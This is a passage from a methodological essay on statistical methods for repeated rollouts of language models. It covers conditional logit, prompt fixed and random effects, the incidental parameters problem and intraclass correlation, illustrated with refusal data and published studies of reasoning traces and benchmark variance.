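Prompts A and B in that table do not affect the estimate of β. The model always refuses A and always complies with B, so each has only one possible pattern of refusals. The numerator and denominator of Lᵢ(β) are then identical, and Lᵢ(β) equals 1 whatever β is. A conditional logit therefore drops prompts whose rollouts all end in the same action. It also drops prompts where the feature never varies, because every possible pattern is then equally likely. The linear regression, however, keeps a prompt with uniform actions as long as its feature varies.

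This cancellation occurs only in the logit. *Binary choice logit models with general fixed effects* (2025) cites Gary Chamberlain's proof that, in the simplest case of two observations per group, the logit is the only regression of this kind that allows the usual kind of estimate that approaches the true value as the number of groups grows.

A conditional logit can still have no finite estimate. With only prompt C, the conditional likelihood e^β / (2e^β + 2) rises towards 1/2 as β increases but never reaches a maximum. Set 3 has the same problem despite its 200 rollouts. On prompt A, every trace without a mention of harm ended in refusal, and on prompt B, every trace with one ended in compliance, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. The linear regression estimate for the same data is −15 points. *On the Existence of Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimates* (2020) shows that software may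 not warn the user about this problem. On an artificial data set with no maximum, the conditional logit command in the statistics package Stata stopped after some iterations and printed spurious results. An enormous odds ratio from a small number of mixed prompts is therefore a reason to check the raw counts.

### Why prompt dummies can mislead in a logit

An ordinary logit with a dummy for each prompt, fitted without the conditioning, can give badly wrong estimates when there are few rollouts per prompt. Linear regression with prompt dummies doesn't have this problem.

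Suppose each prompt has two rollouts, one whose trace mentions harm and one whose trace doesn't. On 30 prompts, only the rollout that mentions harm ends in refusal, and on 10 prompts, only the other rollout does. These 40 prompts are called discordant pairs, and prompts where both rollouts act alike drop out of the analysis.

If exactly one rollout in a pair ended in refusal, the conditional logit model gives a probability of e^β / (1 + e^β) that it was the one mentioning harm. Setting this probability equal to the observed share, 30 out of 40, gives an estimated odds ratio e^β of 3. This is the number of pairs in which only the rollout mentioning harm ended in refusal (30) divided by the number in which only the other rollout did (10).

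With dummies, the researcher estimates a baseline for each prompt from its two rollouts. The best-fitting baseline makes the expected number of refusals equal the actual number, which is one. The two predicted probabilities therefore sum to 1, which requires αᵢ = −β/2. The predicted probability of refusal is then e^(β/2) / (1 + e^(β/2)) for the rollout that mentions harm, and 1 minus that for the other. The regression sets the first probability equal to 30 out of 40, so e^(β/2) is 3 and the estimated odds ratio e^β is 9.

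Adding more prompts would not correct the estimate. With 300 pairs one way and 100 the other, the dummies would still give 9, but with a narrower confidence interval. Each new prompt adds two rollouts but also another baseline to estimate from them. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described this difficulty, now known as the incidental parameters problem, in 1948. *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effects* (2018) describes the imprecision of the baselines as leaking into the estimate of interest.

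The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rollouts per prompt, but it can matter even when that number is fairly large. With many prompts, the confidence interval becomes so narrow that a small bias can put the true value outside it. *probitfe and logitfe* (2016), which presents software that corrects the bias, warns that uncorrected intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should, even in large samples.

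The problem is mild when a data set has few prompts and many rollouts of each. Zhuang and Aranguri's data set, with 55 requests and 500 rollouts of each, comes close to this. Yamaguchi and colleagues' data set, with 1,946 prompts and five traces of each, is much closer to the example of 30 and 10 pairs, so a logit with prompt dummies would exaggerate any association in it. Conditional logit is safe for both designs.

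### What a random intercept does with the prompts

Many researchers use a random intercept instead of fixed effects. The regression is

Yᵢⱼ = α + βXᵢⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where uᵢ is the amount by which prompt i's baseline differs from the average baseline. Instead of estimating each uᵢ freely, the researcher treats them all as draws from one distribution, usually a normal one with variance σ²u. Only that variance has to be estimated, however many prompts there are. The standard errors are usually smaller than with fixed effects because differences between prompts also help to determine β.

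Those differences can also bias the estimate. The method assumes that uᵢ is unrelated to the feature, so that prompts that draw more refusals for other reasons don't also draw more mentions of harm. Scenario confounding violates this assumption, and the coefficient on mentions of harm then partly reflects the prompts' high baseline refusal rates.

When every prompt has n rollouts, a linear regression with a random intercept gives this slope:

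random-intercept slope = (S_W × within slope + λ × S_B × between slope) / (S_W + λ × S_B)

S_W is the feature's variation within prompts, Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ)². S_B is its variation between prompts, n Σᵢ (X̄ᵢ − X̄)². The factor λ is the weight that the between variation keeps:

λ = σ²e / (σ²e + nσ²u)

Here σ²e is the variance of the action within prompts after accounting for the feature. The formula gives the pooled slope when λ is 1 and the within slope when λ is 0. If the ICC is 0.5, σ²e and σ²u are equal, and with 16 rollouts per prompt, λ is 1 / (1 + 16), or 1/17.

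A weight of 1/17 is too small to matter for many features, but it multiplies S_B, which can be far larger than S_W when the feature depends mainly on the prompt. The table shows the slope that a random-intercept model would give if the within slope were 0, the between slope were 1 and the ICC were 0.5.

| Rollouts per prompt | λ | Slope if 36% of the feature's variation lies between prompts | Slope if 95% does |
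|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1/17 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The true within-prompt slope is zero in every row. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the random-intercept estimate is close to zero for a feature that varies a good deal from sample to sample. For a feature that mostly restates the prompt, the estimate is 0.53, which comes entirely from differences between prompts. The formula is exact only for linear regressions, but a logit model with a random intercept mixes the within-prompt and between-prompt associations in much the same way.

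### Adding the prompt average as its own term

The economist Yair Mundlak proposed a simple remedy in 1978, which is to keep the random intercept and add the prompt's average as a second predictor:

Yᵢⱼ = α + βXᵢⱼ + γX̄ᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The average X̄ᵢ accounts for the part of the baseline that is correlated with the feature. In a linear regression, β therefore equals the fixed-effects estimate, and γ is the between slope minus the within slope. For Set 3, β would be −0.15 and γ would be 1.27 − (−0.15) = 1.42. Some researchers instead enter Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ and X̄ᵢ, whose coefficients are the within slope and the between slope.

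Unlike fixed effects, this version estimates both the within-prompt and between-prompt associations, but γ doesn't separate the scenario's effect on actions through the reasoning from confounding by the scenario.

In a logit version of this regression, β only approximates the conditional logit estimate. With few rollouts per prompt, each prompt's average is a noisy measure of the true rate at which the language model produces the feature on that prompt, which pulls the estimated between slope towards the within slope. This noise does not affect the estimate of β in a linear regression.

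A researcher can also test whether the random intercept alone would have been good enough. The Hausman test, named after the economist Jerry Hausman, compares the slopes from the two methods:

H = (fixed-effects slope − random-intercept slope)² / (SE²_fixed − SE²_random)

The Hausman statistic, H, compares the slopes from prompt fixed effects and a random-intercept model. It is the squared difference between the two slopes divided by the difference between their squared standard errors. If the prompts' baselines are unrelated to the feature, both methods estimate the same slope and H should usually be small. Suppose fixed effects give a slope of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and the random-intercept model gives 0.22 with a standard error of 0.03. Then H is 0.12² / (0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.0144 / 0.0016 = 9. H would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the baselines and the feature were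 unrelated, so the researcher should reject the random-intercept model.

A low value of H is weaker evidence. If the features don't vary within most prompts, the fixed-effects slope will be imprecise, and H can be small even when the random-intercept estimate is badly wrong. The formula also assumes that the ordinary standard errors are correct. Testing whether γ is zero in Mundlak's regression answers the same question and works with the clustered standard errors described below, so it is often the better choice.

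### Associations that differ from prompt to prompt

All of these regressions estimate a single slope shared by all prompts, but the real slopes may differ between prompts. For example, mentioning harm might be associated with a refusal rate 40 percentage points higher on a request for a threatening letter and 20 points lower on a request about investors. A fixed-effects regression would then estimate a weighted average of the two slopes, which could be close to zero even though the association is strong on both prompts.

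Random slopes let the association vary from prompt to prompt. The researcher replaces β with β + bᵢ, where bᵢ is a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the average slope and the standard deviation of the slopes. The standard deviation matters when applying the result to a new prompt. If the average is +10 points and the standard deviation is 20, roughly three in ten new prompts would have a negative association.

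Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, used random slopes to study how long models reason when told to lie. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions under instructions to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. They kept 20 runs of the full set for one model, 19 for another and 11 for the third. Because each instruction creates a different prompt, their regression groups the data by question rather than by prompt. It gives each question its own baseline length of reasoning and its own effect for each instruction. In all three models, instructions to tell the truth produced less reasoning than either of the others.

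The random intercepts do little harm here because the researchers assigned the instructions. Every question appeared under all three instructions about equally often, so the predictor's average is nearly the same for every question, and there is almost no between-question association to mix with the within-question one. Researchers who code traces can't rely on this balance, because what the model writes determines which traces have the feature.

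Estimating random slopes also takes a lot of data. When Morales and colleagues added question categories to the regression for Qwen-3.5-9b, the fit was singular, meaning the data could not support separate estimates of all the spreads. They did not interpret those results. A singular fit is a particular risk when most prompts have only a few rollouts with the feature.

Variation in slopes affects standard errors as well. An ordinary standard error treats every rollout as a separate piece of evidence. If one prompt has a steeper slope than average, though, the regression's errors on that prompt all follow the same pattern, and 500 rollouts of it amount to much less than 500 independent observations. Clustered standard errors allow for this. They add up the products of adjusted feature and residual within each prompt before squaring:

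Variance of β = Σᵢ [Σⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ) êᵢⱼ]² / [Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ)²]²

The residual êᵢⱼ is the part of the adjusted action that the regression doesn't explain. Errors with the same sign within a prompt now add together instead of being treated as independent noise.

If a study samples 500 rollouts on each of 20 prompts, and half the traces on each prompt have the feature, an ordinary standard error for the gap in refusal rates would be about 0.01 or less. But if the true gaps differ across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the average gap for prompts of this kind is at least 0.20 / √20, or about 0.045. Adding prompts would lower that minimum, but sampling another 500 rollouts of each prompt would not.

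The right unit to cluster on depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested whether shortening the reasoning in an agent's history makes the agent reason less afterwards, using repeated continuations of each history. The median change in later reasoning was −32.0%, with a 95% interval of −38.8% to −24.3% when clustering by history and −37.4% to −26.0% when resampling the 12 tasks behind the histories. Tasks are the natural unit for predicting results on a new task. But 12 is a small number for estimating how much tasks vary, so the task-based interval is narrower but not necessarily more accurate.

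### A within-question study of ten reasoning models

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, published by researchers at Meta and New York University in September 2025, uses question fixed effects to examine which properties of a reasoning trace go with a correct answer. The researchers used ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek R1 and several sizes of Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. The questions were 300 mathematics problems from HARP, which is drawn from US national competitions, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question 16 times, giving 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

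The researchers measured three features of each trace. Length is the number of characters. The review ratio is the share of those characters in passages where the model checks, restates or goes back over earlier material, as labelled by another model, Llama 4 Maverick. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps that the model abandons. To measure it, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet draw each trace as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned attempts. An abandoned step counts as failed even if it is correct, and a trace with no failed steps can still end in a wrong answer.

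For each feature, they subtracted the question's average from each trace's value, did the same for correctness, and correlated the results. They dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, reasoning that these provide no signal. Dropping them strengthens the correlation, because a question whose traces vary in length but are all right or all wrong would otherwise count as showing no association. In a conditional logit, dropping them would not affect the estimates. The correlations therefore describe only questions that a model sometimes, but not always, answers correctly.

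Shorter traces were more often correct for most models on both sets of questions. Traces with a lower review ratio were also more often correct for most models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on mathematics. The failed-step fraction, the share of steps that were abandoned, was the most consistent of the three measures. Traces with a lower fraction were more often correct in all ten models on both mathematics and science, and the correlation was statistically significant in every case.

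In mathematics, the associations were clearest on the three hardest problem levels. On easier problems the direction varied, and some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces or more review. In samples of this size, a statistically significant association can still be weak. With 3,000 traces, a correlation of 0.04 would pass the usual 5% threshold.

Subtracting question averages doesn't remove the effect of temperature differences among traces for the same question. For nine of the models, the 16 traces came from four temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0. If a higher temperature makes traces both longer and less accurate, some of the association between length and accuracy could be due to temperature. Using a separate baseline for each combination of question and temperature would remove that part. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran only at a temperature of 1.0, and its failed-step fraction still predicted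 correctness, so temperature can't fully explain the association between that feature and correctness.

As a check, the researchers fitted a logit with a random intercept for each question. Whenever the within-question correlation was significant, the logit coefficient was also significant, with the same sign. They call this a second line of evidence, but it is not very independent of the correlation, because the regression leaves out the question average and so its coefficient includes some of the between-question association. For length, differences in difficulty probably give the between-question association the same sign as the within-question one. Mixing the two would then leave the sign unchanged and could make the result look stronger.

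They then used the features to choose answers. For each of 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and for each GPQA-Diamond question, they sampled 64 traces and kept the one that ranked best on a feature. Picking the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction improved every model's accuracy on both sets, by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick on AIME. Picking by length or review ratio gave smaller gains, and length did not help GPT-OSS-120B on AIME. On a further set of HARP problems, choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that these models had been trained on the problems.

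The reranking in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* shows that the association is strong enough to be useful for sorting the rollouts of one question. The paper presents this as causal evidence, but reranking selects among finished traces without changing them, so the same gains would appear if some other property of the trace caused both the abandoned steps and the wrong answer.

In a further experiment, the researchers changed the traces themselves. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They compared these continuations with ones generated after deleting the branch and after replacing it with a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

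| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points, which is much better evidence that the text of a trace affects its final answer. The size of the effect is less certain because every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer. Cutting almost any late passage from such a trace might help, since the model gets to try again from an earlier point. The researchers did not compare the result with deleting an equally long passage that was not a failed branch.

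The outcome here is correctness, not a choice between values. A mathematics problem has a right answer, and an abandoned line of calculation could plausibly confuse a model trying to find it. There is no obvious equivalent for an agent deciding whether to mislead investors. The study shows that repeated traces of one question can differ in ways that predict the outcome, and researchers could use its method with refusal as the action. It does not estimate how well mentions of harm would predict refusal.

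Two papers from 2026 bear on the finding about length, though neither repeats the design. *To Think or Not to Think* measured how far each trace's length was from the average length of the correct traces for the same question. On questions that a model solved some of the time, accuracy was highest near that average or slightly below it, and fell for much shorter or longer traces. On easy and very hard questions, length made little difference. If this is right, a single slope misses part of the pattern, because traces can also be too short. But part of the peak may come from the method. When a question has only two or three correct traces, their lengths are necessarily close to their own average, while the wrong traces can be any length.

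*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers tend to have longer traces than its right ones on three data sets. The comparison pools all the questions, and the paper also finds that traces are longer for harder problems. Difficulty could therefore explain the difference, so the result is consistent with the within-question finding but does not replicate it.

### A prompt random intercept without the prompt average

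Some reasoning models switch between languages mid-trace, which linguists call code-switching. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied whether code-switching is associated with correct answers. Their largest analysis covers 80,532 responses to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. The responses came from three models and 120 versions of them that the researchers fine-tuned on translation or reasoning tasks.

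The study fitted a logit for whether the answer was correct, using the main language of the trace, several measures of language switching, the data set and the original model as predictors. The regression had random intercepts for prompt and language, but no prompt averages. Traces written mainly in English were more likely to end in a correct answer than traces written mainly in the language of the prompt (coefficient 0.43, 95% interval 0.32 to 0.54, odds ratio about 1.5). Among traces that mixed languages, accurate use of the switched words was associated with correct answers (0.18), while more frequent switching (−0.10) and higher fluency ratings (−0.07) were associated with wrong ones.

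Lin and Jurgens say that a regression of this kind prevents question difficulty from trivially explaining such estimates, but a random intercept does this only partly. If models tend to reason in English on easier questions, some of that difference between questions will remain in the coefficient of 0.43. With about 19 responses to each question in each language, the remaining share may be small, but the earlier table shows that it also depends on how strongly the question determines the language of the trace. Adding each prompt's share of English traces to the regression would remove this difference from the coefficient.

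That addition would still not produce the within-prompt association as defined here. The 19 or so responses to each question come from different models or differently trained versions, not from repeated sampling of one model, so comparing them means comparing versions. The regression includes the number of training examples and a baseline for each of the three original models, but no baseline for each trained version. A version whose training improved its answers and also led it to reason in English more often would contribute to the 0.43, even if the language of the trace did not affect the answer.

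The coefficient can therefore mean that English reasoning is more common on questions that are easier for other reasons, that better versions use more English, that a given version does better when it happens to reason in English, or some combination. It is a reasonable basis for predicting which responses in a similar collection are correct. To isolate the association across repeated runs, Lin and Jurgens would need to sample each version several times on each question and subtract that version's average on that question.

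## How much variation lies between prompts and how much within them

Repeated sampling can reveal a within-prompt association only if the model acts differently on different runs of the same prompt. Researchers measure this by splitting the variance in the model's actions into a part between prompts and a part within them. The within-prompt part limits how much any feature of the trace can explain when the prompt stays the same. The split also helps researchers decide how many prompts to use and how many rollouts to take of each.

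### Splitting the variance of a yes-or-no action

Let pᵢ be the rate at which the model would refuse prompt i over an unlimited number of rollouts, and let p̄ be the average of these rates over all prompts. A yes-or-no variable with rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of refusal is therefore p̄(1 − p̄) over all rollouts and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) within prompt i. The two are related as follows, where E means the average over prompts:

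Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

The average of pᵢ² is p̄² + Var(pᵢ), so the average of the within-prompt variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is p̄ − p̄² − Var(pᵢ). Adding the between-prompt variance, Var(pᵢ), gives the total, p̄(1 − p̄). The ICC is the between-prompt variance divided by this total. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same law of total variance to benchmark scores, with questions in place of prompts.

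Suppose a model never refuses four of ten prompts, always refuses another four, and refuses the remaining two half the time. The overall refusal rate is 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25. Eight prompts have rates 0.5 away from the average, so the between-prompt variance is 8 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.20. Responses vary only within the two mixed prompts, so the average within-prompt variance is 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05. The ICC is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

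Even a feature that predicted every deviation from a prompt's usual behaviour would explain at most 20% of the variance in refusal. All the evidence for it would come from two prompts, and sampling the other eight more often would add none. Reasoning could still account for more than 20% of the variance, because it may also affect which prompts the model always refuses.

The variance of the coded feature also splits into a between-prompt part and a within-prompt part. If qᵢ is the share of prompt i's traces that mention harm, then Var(X) = Var(qᵢ) + E[qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)]. Suppose the rate is 5% on the four prompts the model never refuses, 95% on the four it always refuses and 50% on the two mixed ones. The between-prompt variance is 0.162 and the within-prompt variance is 0.088, so the feature's ICC is 0.65. The mixed prompts contribute only 0.050 of the within-prompt variance, and the other 0.038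 comes from prompts where the action never changes. Even if mentions of harm matched refusals exactly on the mixed prompts, differences between prompts would account for 78% of the pooled covariance between feature and action.

Two features coded from the same texts can differ widely in how much of their variance lies between prompts. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) divides the variance in creative output among prompts, choice of model and repeated sampling. Prompts accounted for 36.4% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 10.6%. For fluency, meaning the quantity of output, the shares were 4.2% and 33.7%. A researcher therefore needs to estimate the ICC for each coded feature and cannot reuse that of the action or of another feature.

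### Correcting for a limited number of rollouts

Sampling noise inflates the spread of the observed refusal rates Ȳᵢ, as it does the weight w on the between slope. With n rollouts per prompt:

Var(Ȳᵢ) = Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n

With two rollouts of each of the ten prompts, the expected variance of the observed rates is 0.20 + 0.05/2 = 0.225. A researcher who divided this by the total variance of 0.25 would conclude that 90% of the variance lies between prompts, when the true figure is 80%. The estimate would be 84% with five rollouts per prompt and 81% with 20. With one it would be 100%, because a single rollout can't show any variation within a prompt.

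Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, correct for this in a study of 16 models on 99 programming problems, with n = 5 runs of each problem. They estimate the within-problem variance by averaging n/(n − 1) × Ȳᵢ(1 − Ȳᵢ) over the problems. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for the tendency of a few runs to understate how much the outcome varies. They then subtract this estimate, divided by n, from the observed variance of the problem averages. For Gemini 3 Flash, the within-problem variance was 0.0636 and the observed variance of the averages was about 0.1027. Subtracting 0.0636/5 leaves 0.0900, so the ICC is 0.0900 / (0.0900 + 0.0636) = 0.59. The subtraction can give a negative result when problems hardly differ, but it did not for any of the 16 models.

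Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) leave out the subtraction in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, and their results show the effect. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that require research, calculation or tools. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, the ICC fell from 0.428 with two trials per question to 0.304 with 64. They describe this fall as the estimate converging, and conclude that complex reasoning needs at least 32 trials.

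Most of the fall comes from the bias in the formula above. Adding the missing term to the 64-trial results gives predicted two-trial ICCs of 0.64 and 0.71 for GPT-4o on the two easier levels, close to the reported 0.648 and 0.706. The match is looser for the 26 hardest questions, with 0.48 predicted and 0.428 reported. The subtraction would remove this bias at any number of trials above one, although an estimate from two trials would still be noisy.

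### Scenario, wording and sample

The variance between prompts can itself come from two places, because two prompts may describe different scenarios or word the same scenario differently. Suppose the ten prompts in the example are five scenarios with two wordings each:

| Scenario | Refusal rate, wording 1 | Refusal rate, wording 2 | Scenario average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
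| 3 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Write p_sw for the refusal rate on wording w of scenario s, and p̄_s for the scenario's average over its wordings. Applying the law of total variance twice gives three terms:

Var(Y) = Var(p̄_s) + E[variance of p_sw within a scenario] + E[p_sw(1 − p_sw)]

Here the variances are 0.10 for scenario, 0.10 for wording and 0.05 for sampling. Scenario and wording each account for half of the 80% of the variance that lies between prompts.

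With only one rollout per wording, a researcher could not separate the last two terms. Scenario 5 would produce one refusal and one compliance half the time, and would then look exactly like scenario 3. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, face this problem. They altered questions from standard benchmarks by adding typos, extra spaces, padding characters or irrelevant text, or by paraphrasing them, in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Each model answered each version once. They split the variance in correctness into two parts:

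Var(Y) = variance of the question averages + average variance across versions of a question

Variation across prompt versions made up roughly half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues call this share an upper bound on the effect of wording, because it also includes any variation that repeated runs of one version would have shown. The bound is probably fairly tight for Claude Opus 4.5, because they ran it at a temperature of zero.

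Their figures may still overstate the effect of ordinary rewording. In the typo setting, each word had a 50% chance of being selected, and word-level corruption of this kind lowered every model's accuracy by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrasing reduced accuracy by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the effects of sampling and wording separately. It asks each question with ten random seeds in one wording, then once in each of 30 wordings at a temperature of zero. However, one answer per wording is a crude measure of that wording's effect. A change of wording that moved the probability of an answer from 45% to 55% could flip the single answer, while a change from 55% to 95% might not show. Taking several rollouts of several wordings of each scenario would keep the two effects separate and measure the effect of wording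 less crudely.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a regression to data of this kind, with random effects for the question, the wording and their combination. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score over many questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance in single answers on the same test to altered wording. These results conflict less than they seem to. Messing used four ordinary prompt templates and no typos, and the two percentages are not comparable because averaging shrinks some sources of variance more than others.

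Fixed effects that give each scenario a single baseline don't hold the prompt fixed if the scenario has several wordings. For example, a wording that names the victim of a fraud may produce both more mentions of harm and more refusals than one that doesn't. This difference between wordings would then look like a within-prompt association. Giving each wording its own baseline removes it.

### Measured values

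Published ICCs from repeated runs mostly concern whether a model answered correctly.

| Task | Models | Questions and runs | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research and tool use) | GPT-4o and GPT-5 with search | 165 questions in three levels, 64 trials each | 0.304 to 0.774 |
| FRAMES (finding and combining facts) | Eight | 50 questions, 64 trials each | 0.496 to 0.735 |
| Recent LeetCode programming problems | 16 | 99 problems, five runs each | 0.59 to 0.95 |

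The GAIA and FRAMES figures come from Mustahsan and colleagues. Their abstract gives a range of 0.4955 to 0.7118 for FRAMES, but their results include a value of 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. The programming figures come from Zhou, Wen and colleagues and apply to the more detailed of their two instructions. With the shorter instruction, o4-mini had an ICC of 0.47, though they exclude that model from their summary statistics because they couldn't control its sampling settings. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the programming problems.

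In most of these cases, more than half of the variance in success lies between questions. That leaves less than half that a feature of the trace could explain within questions.

An ICC depends on the mix of prompts as well as on the model. If a researcher added ten harmless requests that the model never refuses to the ten prompts above, the ICC would rise from 0.80 to 0.87, with no change in how the model treats any prompt. A high ICC therefore does not show that a model is consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret the rise from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions as an improvement in consistency. Their figures imply that the variance within questions roughly doubled, from 0.044 to 0.094. The ICC rose because the variance between questions grew even more, from 0.019 to 0.160, as GPT-5 began to solve some questions reliably. A study of what predicts success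 within a question would therefore have more variation to analyze with GPT-5, despite its higher ICC.

There is less evidence on safety-relevant actions. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four small models, five at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label, so more than 70% received the same label all 20 times.

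Larsen does not report an ICC, but the results allow a rough lower bound on it. Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's responses that received its most common label. With five responses, the estimated within-prompt variance of refusal can't exceed one minus this index. If four of the five are refusals, for example, the index is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, Gemma 3 12B's average index was 0.964, so its within-prompt variance was at most 0.036. The model refused 78.5% of the time, which gives a total variance of 0.169. At least 79% of the variance therefore lay between prompts.

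The same calculation gives lower bounds of 55% for Llama 3.1 8B and 21% for Qwen3-8B, though the latter is too low to be very informative. All three bounds assume that each model's refusal rate at a temperature of 1.0 was close to its overall rate, because Larsen reports only the overall rate for each model. The bounds come from small models answering plainly harmful requests and may not hold for agents in long simulated jobs.

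The sampling temperature also changes the split. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests that drew more than one label in five responses rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at 1.0. Some of these differences in labels come from the judge's inconsistency, which also counts as within-prompt variance. The programming study used a temperature of 0.3, so its ICCs would probably be lower at the higher temperatures common in studies of reasoning traces.

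### A reasoning code that barely depends on the scenario

Some codes vary so little between scenarios that a between-prompt association is hardly possible. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) coded moral reasoning using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages, which range from concern with punishment and self-interest, through social expectations and rules, to abstract principles. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, such as whether to steal food or divert a trolley. They used three instructions for each dilemma and collected three responses to each combination. A judge model assigned a stage to each response.

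The average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen-food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and 86% of all responses were at stage 5 or 6. The variance of the six dilemma averages is about 0.014, and the published distribution of stages has a variance of about 0.61, so dilemmas account for roughly 2% of the variation. This figure is approximate because the published distribution implies a mean of 5.12, while the dilemma averages have a mean of 5.44. Because stages are whole numbers, scores that average 5.44 must have a variance of at least 0.246, so dilemmas account for no more than 6% of the variation.

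The paper also reports an ICC above 0.90, but this concerns differences between models. Kasat and colleagues treat the 13 models as the subjects and the six dilemmas as the raters, so their ICC is high when models keep the same positions relative to one another from dilemma to dilemma. It would contradict the result above only if it were the between-prompt share defined here, since almost all the variation in stage would then come from the dilemmas. Because it measures something different, it does not belong in a table with the GAIA and programming values.

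The ICC also doesn't show that the dilemmas make little difference, although the paper interprets it that way. The paper uses ICC(3,1), which normally ignores differences between the raters' averages, and the raters here are the dilemmas. If the trolley problem had raised every model's stage by one, the ICC would have been the same. The narrow range of the dilemma averages is better evidence for the paper's claim that the models reason in much the same style whatever the dilemma.

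The average stage was 5.20 when the researchers simply asked for a response and 5.61 when they told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. This effect of wording was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the gap between the dilemmas with the highest and lowest averages.

When a feature's between-scenario share is low, the scenario hardly affects the feature, so scenario confounding can contribute little to an association between the feature and the action. Kasat and colleagues found a fairly strong association between the stage of the reasoning and the action chosen (0.61 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1). Differences between dilemmas probably explain little of it, but differences between the 13 models could explain a good deal. A researcher would need far more than three responses to each prompt to see whether one model acts differently when it reasons at a different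 stage.

### Choosing the number of prompts and rollouts

With 1,000 rollouts, a researcher could sample 20 from each of 50 prompts or two from each of 500. Estimating each prompt's average uses one degree of freedom, so the number of within-prompt degrees of freedom is the number of rollouts minus the number of prompts. That leaves 950 with 50 prompts and 500 with 500 prompts.

| | 50 prompts, 20 rollouts each | 500 prompts, 2 rollouts each |
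|---|---|---|
| Within-prompt degrees of freedom | 950 | 500 |
| Standard error of the average refusal rate | 0.064 | 0.021 |
| Standard error of the within slope, if all prompts share one slope | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| Standard error of the within slope, if slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 | 0.043 | 0.046 |

The row for the average refusal rate uses the variances from the ten-prompt example, 0.20 between prompts and 0.05 within them. The rows for the within slope assume that about half the traces on every prompt have the feature and about half the rollouts end in refusal.

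Using 500 prompts gives far more precise estimates of differences between prompts than using 50. The 50-prompt design is better for estimating the within-prompt slope if that slope is the same for every prompt, but it loses most of this advantage if the slope varies, because 50 prompts provide only a small sample of slopes. It also shows how the slope varies, which is very hard to estimate from two rollouts per prompt.

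Two rollouts per prompt also give a poor estimate of each prompt's feature rate. If the feature's ICC is 0.30, real differences between prompts make up only 46% of the variance in observed feature rates with two rollouts, and 90% with 20. Adding more prompts doesn't remove the resulting bias in the between-prompt slope, so the researcher has to correct for it using the within-prompt variance.

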